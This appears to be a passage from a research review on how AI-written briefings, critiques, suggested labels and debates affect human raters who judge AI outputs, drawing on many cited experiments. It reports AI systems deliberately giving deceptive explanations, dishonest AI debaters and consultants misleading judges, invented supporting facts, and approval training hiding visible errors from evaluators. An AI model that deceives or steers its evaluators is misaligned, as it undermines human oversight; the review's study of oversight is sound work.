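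In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced wrong explanations. They asked 1,192 people to rate news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then showed them feedback from GPT-3 and let them revise their ratings. About half of the feedback was deceptive. Some participants saw only a label, "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", while others also saw a reason.

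A deceptive label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation shifted these ratings by a further 0.32 and 0.72 points. The label accounted for about 70% of the total shift, so an organiser who removed the explanation but kept the label would leave most of the effect in place.

People who did well on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were not measurably better protected. Explanations that did not logically support their conclusion were less persuasive, but only for false headlines. Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did. This may be partly because people who already lean towards the truth have less room to move further towards it.

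### Links and visible mistakes

Many chatbots now add links to their answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether the links help. Each of 308 people answered eight difficult questions with help from an AI that always gave an answer and was wrong half the time. The experimenters varied whether the AI's answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

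| What came with the AI's answer | Participants right when the AI was right | Participants right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

The figures in the last column are low partly because the experimenters chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. Explanations made participants follow the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. Links made them follow it more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong.

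Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, yet links made participants more confident in their answers. When the AI was wrong and links were available, participants were right 37.0% of the time if they clicked and 24.2% if they did not. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not explain the whole gap. An organiser who wants raters to use a source should therefore put the relevant passage on the page rather than only link to it.

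Explanations that contradicted themselves sometimes helped people catch a wrong answer. One explanation in the experiment claimed that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants were right 30.3% of the time after self-contradictory explanations and 16.7% of the time after consistent explanations of wrong answers. Si and colleagues similarly found that when workers overruled a wrong explanation, they did so about two-fifths of the time because they noticed that the explanation contradicted itself.

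Showing reasoning helps evaluators spot contradictions, but this advantage may not last, because training on human approval tends to remove such visible mistakes.

### Separating the layers of a fact-check

The experiment behind the strawberry page tested the layers separately. Jain and colleagues had their AI fact-checker and human raters judge 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. The AI was right about 87.7% of them, while individual raters without help were right about 75.1%, so asking people to check everything would have made the labels worse. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time. The researchers let the AI decide the other 1,638 sentences and asked how best to help people judge these 280.

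The ten experiments each used a separate group of raters, with an average of 72 per group. One group worked unassisted, and the other nine each had a different kind of assistance, ranging from only search results to the full page with a confidence score. One of the nine saw a pair of AI fact-checks arguing for opposite verdicts.

Unassisted raters were correct about 67.3% of the time. (One chart's caption gives 69.3%, but the paper's statistical appendix and more detailed results support the lower figure.) Raters who saw search results and quotations selected by the AI were correct 73.3% of the time, and this was the only one of the nine kinds of assistance to produce a statistically significant improvement. Raters who saw only search results were correct 68.7% of the time, so the AI's choice of quotations was apparently the useful part.

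The evidence for that improvement is moderate. The p-value was 0.023, but with nine comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about a fifth of the time. Evidence-only briefings did significantly better than a verdict with a confidence score, and better than the paired fact-checks, but not significantly better than the full page.

Differences are clearer when the results are split by whether the AI's verdict was right, as the table below does for both fact-checking experiments. Like the analysis by Berger and colleagues, the table applies d′ and c to the AI's verdict as advice, even for people who never saw the verdict, so a negative c means people leaned towards it.

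| Experiment and briefing | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims, 2023: no help | 61% | 49% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 | −0.65 |
| Gemini sentences, 2025: no help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 0.85 | −0.14 |
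| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 1.18 | −0.23 |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 0.95 | −0.60 |

The last two columns and the 45% figure are new calculations from the published rates. The 45% figure follows from the group's overall accuracy of 69.8%.

In the Google DeepMind study, quotations helped raters when the AI was right and did not measurably hurt them when it was wrong, though the margins of error for similar comparisons suggest that a loss of about five percentage points is still possible. Adding reasoning and verdicts produced the largest gain when the AI was right and the largest loss when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdicts were only slightly better than unassisted raters at telling good advice from bad, but much more willing to side with the AI.

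Some leaning towards the AI was justified, because it was right about three in five of these sentences. For raters with a d′ of 0.95, a c of about −0.45 would have maximized accuracy, so their actual c of −0.60 lowered their overall accuracy very little. But it made them worse at catching the AI's errors, and catching them is the main reason for employing people on these sentences.

The 2023 explanations were more informative than this. They raised d′ from 0.25 to 0.74, and with only 16 workers in each group, the remaining gap between explanations and passages could easily be due to chance. The difference in c is harder to attribute to chance. The reasoning traces in Palod and colleagues' experiment similarly informed people while making them more willing to accept answers.

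All 280 sentences had low AI confidence scores, but showing raters the score did not solve the problem. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw the score beside the full page still did significantly worse than unassisted raters. Showing only the verdict and the score had the same effect, but smaller. A verdict alone also lowered accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong, but not by a statistically significant amount.

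Better pay did not solve the problem either. Jain and colleagues repeated three of the experiments with a bonus that doubled the hourly rate of raters who were at least 80% accurate. Unassisted raters improved on the sentences the AI had got wrong, from 61.4% to 67.1%, so the bonus apparently made them try harder. But raters with the full page still did worse than unassisted raters on those sentences.

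### How routing reached 91.3%

The AI correctly judged roughly 1,513 of the 1,638 sentences that it decided alone. It would have correctly judged only 169 of the other 280, for an overall accuracy of 87.7%. When the experimenters replaced its verdicts on those 280 with the majority vote of unassisted raters, about 200 were correct and overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. A later group of 264 raters saw search results and quotations, and their majority vote was correct for 84.5% of the 280, or roughly 237, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%.

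The gain of two percentage points probably overstates the benefit of showing evidence. The unassisted votes came from the first round of the study, while the assisted votes came from a later round open to earlier participants. The experimenters also chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences they measured accuracy on, which tends to inflate both totals.

Practice made a difference by the final round, when many raters had experience with this task or similar ones. Unassisted raters judged the 280 hard sentences correctly about 74.1% of the time, up from 67.3%. With routing, their majority vote brought total accuracy to 90.3%. Showing evidence raised it only to 90.5%, and the effect on individual raters was not statistically significant. Showing the full page with a confidence score now lowered individual accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

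Part of the reason may be that following the AI's verdict lowers accuracy more as raters improve. A rater who copies the AI on these sentences will be right 60.5% of the time, which is about 7 points below the 67.3% that a new rater would otherwise score and about 14 points below the 74.1% that a practised rater would. Practised raters may also have learned to find good sources by themselves, which would make the AI's quotations less useful. Jain and colleagues did not test either explanation, but their results suggest that an organiser should not assume that a briefing that helped new raters will still help them months later.

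### When the AI shows only a probability

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) studies a similar division of labour but concludes that assisting people adds almost nothing. It also recommends showing people the AI's prediction in full, which seems to contradict the case for evidence-only briefings.

Agarwal and colleagues asked participants to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o, without internet access, supplied only a probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements marked 70% were true. Participants saw no quotations or reasoning, but they could follow a link to a Google search or look elsewhere.

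The analysis depends on V(x), the chance that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing an AI probability of x. If the AI decides alone, its chance of being right is the larger of x and 1 − x. A person should decide only when V(x) is higher than that. Agarwal and colleagues estimated V from the first stage, in which 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. People did better than the AI when x was between about 0.33 and 0.69. At 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. Outside that range, people would have done better to copy the AI.

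The shape of V also determines how much to disclose. Suppose the AI gives one statement a 40% chance of being true and another 60%. The designer can show people these figures or report the average, 50%, for both. Full disclosure gives an average accuracy of [V(0.4) + V(0.6)] / 2, while reporting the average gives V(0.5). If V is convex (curved upwards like a bowl), full disclosure is at least as good. The estimated curve was approximately convex, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend disclosing the exact probability for every case that people decide. But the curve was nearly flat between 0.33 and 0.69, so the benefit is small.

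In the second stage, 2,000 people tested the resulting policies:

| What people saw | AI decides confident cases | People decide every case |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's probability for each statement | 74.9% | 72.3% |
| Only an average for the statements they received | 74.7% | 68.9% |

The AI alone would have scored 73.3%. Letting people decide the uncertain cases therefore helped, but showing them the AI's probability in those cases added only 0.2 percentage points, which could be chance. Showing it helped much more when people had to decide every case.

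Participants gave the AI too little weight, mainly because they trusted their own research too much. When they said that a statement was certainly false, it was true 29% of the time. In a statistical model of their judgments, removing this overconfidence raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI's figure added only 0.1 points. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement that the AI rated certainly true than on one it rated 50% likely to be true, but this had little effect on accuracy.

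### Why the two designs give different results

A probability near 50% gives the reader almost no information about whether a statement is true. The AI's confident predictions are more informative, but under routing, people never see them. That would explain why disclosing the remaining probabilities made little difference. A quotation can still be useful when the AI is unsure what to conclude from it. For example, an AI that found both 58.8 mg and the range of 5 to 50 mg might give the strawberry sentence a 50% chance of being accurate. Seeing the two figures would help a rater judge the sentence much more than seeing the 50% would.

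The difference in what people saw may also explain why one study found too much reliance and the other too little. Participants could easily set aside a bare number after doing their own research, but a page of reasoning that cites sources and ends in a verdict is harder to dismiss, particularly for someone who does not know the subject. The studies also use different standards. Jain and colleagues count it as over-reliance when assisted raters do worse than unassisted ones on items the AI gets wrong, while Agarwal and colleagues compare people with an ideal reader over all cases. The same group could fail both tests by following bad advice on some items and ignoring good advice on others.

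A briefing can thus disclose a probability in full without giving a verdict. "The AI puts the chance that this is accurate at 55%" gives a rater little reason to defer, whereas "Accurate, confidence 55%" gives a verdict. Both messages carry the same information, so the difference would be a framing effect. Neither study compared them or tested whether adding a calibrated probability to a set of quotations helps or harms. Agarwal and colleagues leave explanations of the AI's predictions to future research.

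The studies agree more closely on practised raters. With routing in place, showing evidence added 0.2 points in the last round of the Google DeepMind study, and disclosing the AI's probability added the same amount in the other study.

Better AI reduces the possible gain further. Agarwal and colleagues recalculated their policies for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with internet access. On its own, the model judged 86.4% of the statements correctly. The best policy would still have sent 13.9% of cases to people, but would have raised overall accuracy by only about 0.4 points. If people had decided every case with the AI's probability in view, accuracy would have fallen to 83.0%. These predictions assume that people would respond to a better AI's probabilities just as they did to GPT-4o's.

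An improvement as small as 0.4 points is hard to interpret because the AI's accuracy is close to the limit of what the answer key can measure. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of the statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the official label, and the label was wrong or ambiguous for 12 of them.

### Evidence for and against each answer

Showing evaluators an AI's verdict prompts them to decide whether they agree with it. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes an alternative called evaluative AI, in which the evaluator starts from a possible answer and asks the AI for evidence for and against it. The AI may rule out unlikely answers or suggest new ones, but it does not have to recommend any. For example, a doctor could ask what evidence in a patient's record supports or counts against pneumonia, then do the same for influenza. Miller wants people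 to rely on the evidence rather than the recommendation, and to control which possibilities they explore.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with 302 people who judged whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. Participants saw six features of each house, such as its age, location and quality of construction. A statistical model calculated how strongly each feature supported a price level:

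weight of evidence = log [P(feature | this price level) / P(feature | the other levels)]

A feature that is twice as common among high-priced houses as among the rest has a weight of log 2 for "high", which counts toward that verdict. A feature that is half as common has a weight of −log 2, which counts against it.

One group saw the price level the model predicted and the evidence about it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three price levels, also without the prediction. The model's predictions were wrong for half of the 12 houses.

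| What participants saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed with it when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| Evidence for the hidden prediction | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence on all three price levels | 53.3% | 24.4% |

Hiding the prediction reduced agreement with the model's mistakes by about 20 percentage points. But when people saw evidence about only one unnamed price level, they also rejected many correct predictions, apparently because they could not tell what the evidence supported. Showing evidence on all three levels prevented most of these extra rejections. Participants who saw all three also gave the most accurate probabilities and took no longer than the others.

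These results support Miller's proposal, but the experiment had no unaided group, so we can't tell from the table how many of the shared mistakes the briefing caused. The task also suited the method unusually well, because a house has a short list of measurable features and the model could put a number on each. Evaluators who check ordinary sentences, by contrast, have to weigh quotations that nobody has scored.

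*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports a less favourable result. The approach did not significantly improve decisions, and people engaged little with the evidence. Their thinking resembled that of people using conventional AI recommendations. Withholding a recommendation doesn't guarantee that people will study the evidence they get instead.

AI-written arguments on both sides have had mixed results too. When Si and colleagues showed workers one explanation of why a claim was true and another of why it was false, accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims where the single explanation had been wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% on claims where it had been right. Arguments differ from evidence because an AI that has to argue for a false claim may invent support for it. For example, one explanation defended the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked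 third in career wins by stating that he did, although he ranked fifth.

### When the selected evidence is slanted

Removing the verdict does not remove the AI's influence if the AI also chose the evidence. In the house-price experiment, anyone who added up the weights could usually work out which price the model favoured. For one house, every feature counted in favour of a medium price, and the evidence against a high price was strong. In a follow-up experiment, every participant who gave reasons and saw the evidence on all three price levels chose "medium", but the correct answer was "high". The model had misjudged the house, and its evidence reflected the same mistake.

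The quotations in the Google DeepMind study could have had a similar slant. The experimenters showed raters a fact-check that agreed with the AI's majority verdict, so when the AI was wrong, the quotations came from a fact-check that had reached the wrong conclusion. Raters who saw these quotations still did no worse than those without help. Jain and colleagues suggest that the evidence may often have been sound even when the verdict was wrong. If so, the sentences that the AI got wrong would be a poor test of misleading evidence. They did not separately measure how raters responded to one-sided quotations.

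The strawberry page's quotations included the range of 5 to 50 mg, so a careful rater shown only the evidence would have had reason for doubt. If the AI had quoted only the US Department of Agriculture's figure of 58.8 mg, removing the reasoning and the verdict would have made little difference.

Incomplete searches can do similar harm even when they favor neither side. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the ten Wikipedia passages lacked some of the evidence needed for 18.5% of the claims. Every group that received help was less accurate on those claims, and accuracy fell most in the groups that saw passages. One worker read about a few Bee Gees tours, found no total, and accepted the false claim that there had been eleven.

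Evidence-only briefings therefore depend on how the search was done. An organiser can show raters the search queries, as the strawberry page did, so they can see whether the AI looked for contrary evidence. Another AI, or a person who has not seen the verdict, could choose the quotations. Raters also need time to search for themselves, because even accurate quotations don't show what is missing.

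## AI-written critiques and suggested labels

Unlike quotations, which may be one-sided by accident, a critique leaves out by design whatever the output gets right. It is useful to a rater who would otherwise have missed an error. But critiques of sound and flawed work look much alike, and a rater who can't check the complaints may simply judge the output by how many there are.

A complaint can also be true but not justify rejecting the output, such as the complaint that the strawberry sentence ignores how widely vitamin C content varies. The rater still has to decide how much each fault matters.

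### What false faults cost

Suppose a rater judges 100 outputs, of which 80 are sound and 20 contain a serious error. Working alone, the rater catches 8 of the 20 errors and wrongly rejects 4 sound outputs. An AI critic finds the error in 16 of the 20 faulty outputs but also reports a serious error in 20 of the 80 sound ones. The rater could reject every output the critic faults or check each complaint first. Suppose that a rater who checks confirms 14 of the 16 real errors but also accepts 5 of the 20 false complaints.

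| What the rater does | Faulty outputs accepted | Sound outputs rejected | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 12 | 4 | 84% | 1.39 | −0.95 |
| Believes every complaint | 4 | 20 | 76% | 1.52 | 0.08 |
| Checks every complaint | 6 | 5 | 89% | 2.06 | −0.50 |

Believing the critic hardly improves a rater's ability to tell sound outputs from faulty ones. It mainly makes the rater stricter, which prevents 8 wrong acceptances but causes 16 extra wrong rejections. That is worthwhile only if accepting a faulty output does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a sound one. Checking the critic's complaints gives most of the benefit with little of the harm, but it requires a rater who can check them.

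The critic in this example finds four out of five errors, yet 20 of its 36 reports are false because sound outputs are much more common than faulty ones. If the AI under evaluation improved until only 5 outputs in 100 contained a serious error, the same critic would make about 4 correct reports and 24 false ones. A critic therefore has to become more accurate as the outputs improve, or a larger share of its reports will be false.

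### Early experiments at OpenAI

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to summarise some aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. They asked labellers to list every fault they could find in summaries by the model, honest summaries by people, and misleading summaries in which a person had planted a flaw. Some labellers worked alone, while others saw up to eight AI-written critiques, which they could adopt with a click.

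The critiques raised the share of planted flaws that labellers found from 27% to 45%. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged 73% of the unaided labellers' criticisms valid, and 71% of the aided labellers'. Because the aided labellers made more criticisms, valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary and invalid ones from about 0.23 to 0.39 (calculated from the published figures).

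The critiques also made labellers harsher towards the model's own summaries. With critiques, labellers found fault with 78% of these summaries, compared with 54% without, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Some of the extra harshness was probably deserved, but the experiment can't show how much because nobody had established how good the summaries were. The model had to criticise every summary, even a perfect one, and every summary leaves something out. In one published sample, four of the model's eight critiques were that an answer about a woman's family did not name her children, and a labeller marked all four as helpful.

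McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic called CriticGPT to review code written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe them, so that the faults were known in advance. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. But CriticGPT also raised more trivial objections and reported more bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones, though still more than unaided contractors did.

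McAleese and colleagues could adjust this trade-off. They generated many critiques of the same code and kept the one with the highest value of

score = predicted human rating + k × number of passages criticised

A larger k favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also include more false ones. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would lead to the best verdicts. The models are now long out of date, but anyone who builds a critic still has to choose how readily it should flag problems.

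They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that one contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a contractor who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The gap is hard to interpret because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had found something, which may have been worse to begin with, and because some contractors may have accepted a complaint that was wrong.

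Both teams also tested a simpler verdict, asking people to choose the better of two answers. Saunders and colleagues found that critiques written by people improved the choices, while any gain from AI-written critiques was too small to distinguish from chance. McAleese and colleagues showed contractors two solutions to a competition programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed. The critiques did not significantly help them pick the right one, though the problems were very hard and the critic was an early version. Even so, helping people list more faults did not reliably improve their verdicts. One reason may be that both answers come with complaints, and the rater still can't tell which complaint is decisive.

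### Critiques for experts

More recent studies have given critiques to people who know the subject. In *EduPanel*, the AI gave the 12 experts written reasons along with its scores for the teaching videos. It detected that one video about cell division placed DNA copying in the wrong phase. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation when they rated the video on their own, though one had commented that they didn't know enough to judge it.

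The experts were worse at noticing the AI's mistakes. They disagreed with 51% of the planted scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. Unfair criticism may be harder to recognise than unfair praise, but there were only 9 generous scores and 17 harsh ones, so the particular items could explain the difference.

After seeing the AI's genuine scores and comments, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points on a five-point scale. But the researcher who set the reference scores had read the AI's comments. When the experts' own blind ratings are used as the reference instead, the gain shrinks to between 0.05 and 0.10 points. No group rated the videos a second time without the AI, so some of this smaller gain may also come from rating them again.

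The largest use of AI critiques so far was at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The organisers gave each of 22,977 submitted papers one AI-written review, clearly labelled and without a score, alongside the human reviews (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, people rated the AI reviews better than human ones at identifying technical errors, by 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points) and to contain technical errors (by 0.22).

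Only 13.8% of the reviewers and chairs who answered the survey said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. This is only weak evidence that the reviews had little influence, because people often don't notice what has swayed them. The survey also can't show whether the AI reviews improved decisions, since nobody knows which papers deserved acceptance.

### One critique, four similar ratings

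In a much smaller trial, reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) looked directly at the ratings people give after reading an AI critique. They took one paper that a machine-learning conference had rejected in 2025. Its four original reviewers had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8 on a ten-point scale. They had ChatGPT write a detailed critique without a score and gave the critique to four new people, who rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6.

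The new ratings are very close together. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared critique, with its long lists of strengths and weaknesses, may have anchored all four people near the borderline. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first value or suggestion a person sees. The critique contained no number, so any anchoring must have come from the points it included and its tone.

The trial can't show that the critique reduced disagreement, because no comparable group rated the paper without it. The original reviewers were different people, and they gave their ratings after the paper's authors had replied to the reviews. The researchers also picked this paper partly because its reviewers disagreed so much. Four new reviewers would probably have disagreed less even without a critique, because a measurement that follows an extreme one usually falls closer to the average.

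The ratings may also have agreed for a simpler reason than anchoring. Only two of the four people opened the paper, so the other two based their ratings on the critique alone. People with the same limited information will tend to agree, even if each weighs it sensibly. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to assign many papers to reviewers at random, with no critique for some reviewers and differently slanted critiques for others.

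### Labels filled in before the rater looks

Some organisations go beyond critiques and fill in the AI's answer for the rater to confirm or change. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 annotators. In the main experiment, annotators read 200 quotations from New York community conversations about COVID-19 and chose which of 20 themes applied to each, such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each quotation. Some annotators saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's labels as plain text, as text marked "from AI", or already highlighted on the form.

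| Measure | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per quotation | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five annotators also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five annotators also chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's measured performance (F1) | 0.47 | 0.79 |

Annotators who saw the suggestions took longer than those who worked alone, perhaps because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. They felt more confident, but did no better on questions that tested whether they understood the task.

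The last row shows what happens when an organisation uses such labels to score the model that suggested them. F1 combines precision (the share of the model's labels that match the answer key) with recall (the share of the key's labels that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns. Its score rose because the answer key had changed to agree with them more. An organisation that saw only the 0.79 would think the model much better at this task than its score against unaided people's labels indicates.

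The suggestions would also have changed what a researcher learned from the conversations. Unaided annotators found "Basing decisions on data" in 4 quotations, whereas annotators who saw GPT-4's labels as text found it in 19. Either number could be wrong, because choosing themes is partly a matter of interpretation and GPT-4 may have noticed some that people overlooked. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the suggestions made the labels worse.

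### Who corrects the suggestions

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task with correct answers. They showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a suggested figure "according to the AI". The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Participants caught 82% of the figures with a mistyped digit and about 77% of those copied from the wrong part of the table. They caught only 31% of the errors they could spot only by applying the reporting rules, which were on the screen.

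Some participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right, and their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others. The extra work therefore mainly raised their threshold for rejecting a suggestion. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect.

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered questions about their attitudes to AI. Those who viewed AI favourably missed more of the wrong suggestions and were less accurate overall, though sceptics changed more figures that were already right. Beck and colleagues call attitude the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of age, sex and ethnicity.

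These results don't justify hiring only sceptics, because four of the seven suggestions that counted towards them were wrong, which favoured suspicious raters. If nine suggestions in ten had been right, the sceptics' unnecessary changes might have outweighed the extra errors they caught. The researchers also did not assign attitudes at random, and every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without them. It suggests that the same page can steer some raters more than others, and that an organiser who recruits mostly AI enthusiasts may miss more of the AI's errors.

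### Why agreement becomes weak evidence

Organisations often treat agreement among raters as a sign of quality. *EduPanel* reports that agreement among its experts rose from 0.38 to 0.50 after they saw the AI's scores, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It treats this as evidence that the AI helps experts judge more consistently. But all 12 experts had seen the same scores, which would bring their ratings closer whether or not those scores were right. Beck and colleagues make this objection to earlier studies of suggested labels, which often measured quality by agreement. They also cite research in which annotators' errors were more systematic when they corrected suggestions than when they worked alone.

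Agreement among raters is weaker evidence when they all copy the same AI-written critique. Suppose half of all outputs are faulty, each rater is right 70% of the time, and five raters all call an output faulty. If they judged independently, the odds that they are right are (0.7 / 0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, a probability of nearly 99%. If they all copied a critique that is right 70% of the time, the probability is only 70%, because their agreement adds no evidence beyond the critique.

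Partial copying is almost as bad. Suppose the five raters all copy the critique on half of the outputs and judge independently on the rest. The chance that all five call a faulty output faulty is then

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.434

and the chance that all five call a sound output faulty is

0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.151

A unanimous verdict of "faulty" therefore has only about a 74% chance of being right. Independent raters seldom all agree, so most unanimous verdicts come from outputs on which everyone copied.

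For the same reason, an organiser can't find a critic's mistakes by looking for outputs that divide the raters. The most persuasive false complaints will lead raters to agree. McAleese and colleagues acknowledged that critics may remove some human biases but introduce "new consistent biases".

Agreement is more informative when some raters have not seen the briefing, or gave a verdict before reading it. Giving raters critiques from different AI models should also help, but less than the same number of independent critiques would. When Schroeder and colleagues had Meta's Llama model label the same quotations, its labels matched GPT-4's (F1 of 0.62) more closely than either model's labels matched those of unaided people (0.44 for Llama and 0.47 for GPT-4).

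## Briefings that argue both sides

When an AI critic reports a fault that doesn't exist, a rater who can't check the claim alone has no counterargument to consider. A two-sided briefing provides one by giving arguments for and against the same output, or one argument for each of two rival answers. In a debate, the two advocates also reply to each other.

Two-sided briefings without those replies have had mixed results. Two-sided explanations of exam answers left people about as ready to accept an answer as before. The paired fact-checks in the Google DeepMind study did not significantly improve raters' verdicts.

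### Why opposed advocates might help

The case for debate rests on four assumptions:

1. Each advocate gains by exposing errors in the other's case.
2. Each advocate knows enough to find those errors and can show the judge evidence of them.
3. The judge recognises an error once an advocate has exposed it.
4. The case for a wrong answer has to contain an error, while the case for the right answer does not.

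If all of these hold, whoever defends the wrong answer must say something that the opponent can refute in front of the judge, so the truth is easier to defend. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, describe this condition as one where it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". An AI trained to win such debates should learn to avoid claims that an opponent could refute.

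Experimenters create the incentive themselves by instructing each debater to win, so their experiments mainly test the other three assumptions. The strawberry sentence gives a reason to doubt the last one. An AI arguing for "Accurate" could cite the 58.8 mg figure without saying anything false. Its opponent could only point out that it had omitted another source's range of 5 to 50 mg, and a judge who didn't know whether the range mattered would be no closer to a verdict.

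### Debates about a hidden text

Michael and colleagues tested debate with 19 human participants, including 12 members of New York University's debating team. A judge who had not read a science-fiction story had to choose between the right answer to a question about it and a plausible wrong one. Two debaters who had read the story each argued for one answer. They could quote short passages, which the software highlighted so the judge knew they were genuine. In the consultancies, which served as a comparison, one person argued for a single answer, which was right half the time. Judges chose correctly in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

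Hiding the text means the judge knows less than the debaters, while the researchers already know the answer to the question. It also guarantees that the debaters have something useful to tell the judge, who can't have learned the plot elsewhere. The verified quotations limit what a dishonest debater can make up.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of task with AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with only the question and the two answers. The researchers also made the AIs more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one a model rated most convincing. Judges' accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive and fell as consultants did. This is the most direct evidence that the truth is easier to defend, because better advocacy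 helped the right side more, but the judges in that part of the study were AI models.

Michael and colleagues examined the roughly two dozen debates in which the judge chose wrongly. In 46% of them, the honest debater, who knew the truth, had left out important evidence. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument that the honest debater did make.

Consultancy is also easy to beat because the consultant is wrong half the time. Dishonest consultants deceived the human judges 40% of the time, which implies judges were right about 88% of the time with honest ones. If the consultant had been right 86% of the time and judges had responded in the same way, consultancy would have matched debate's 84% accuracy.

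Results are weaker when there is no hidden text. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael mentions that DeepMind researchers tried debate on tasks without a source text, using weaker AI models as judges, and did not get positive results.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Evaluators have no strong views about the plot of a story they haven't read, but they often do about medicine or politics. Irving and Askell feared that a debater's best strategy on those subjects might be to reinforce a judge's bias.

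Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested whether judges with strong beliefs about a subject still recognise an error once it has been exposed. They chose 68 people from 650 candidates, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged specific claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less effectively than surgical masks. They gave an answer, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant over three rounds, and then answered again. The AIs could cite reference sources.

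Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points both for judges with mainstream views and for sceptics. Consultancy lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% in the mainstream group and raised it from 59.3% to 64.3% among sceptics. Final accuracy was therefore higher with debate than with consultancy, by 15.2 points for the mainstream group and 4.7 points for the sceptics, though the smaller difference could be due to chance.

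Consultants often persuaded judges even when they were wrong. Judges switched answers 75% of the time when a consultant correctly contradicted their first answer, and 51% of the time when a consultant wrongly contradicted it.

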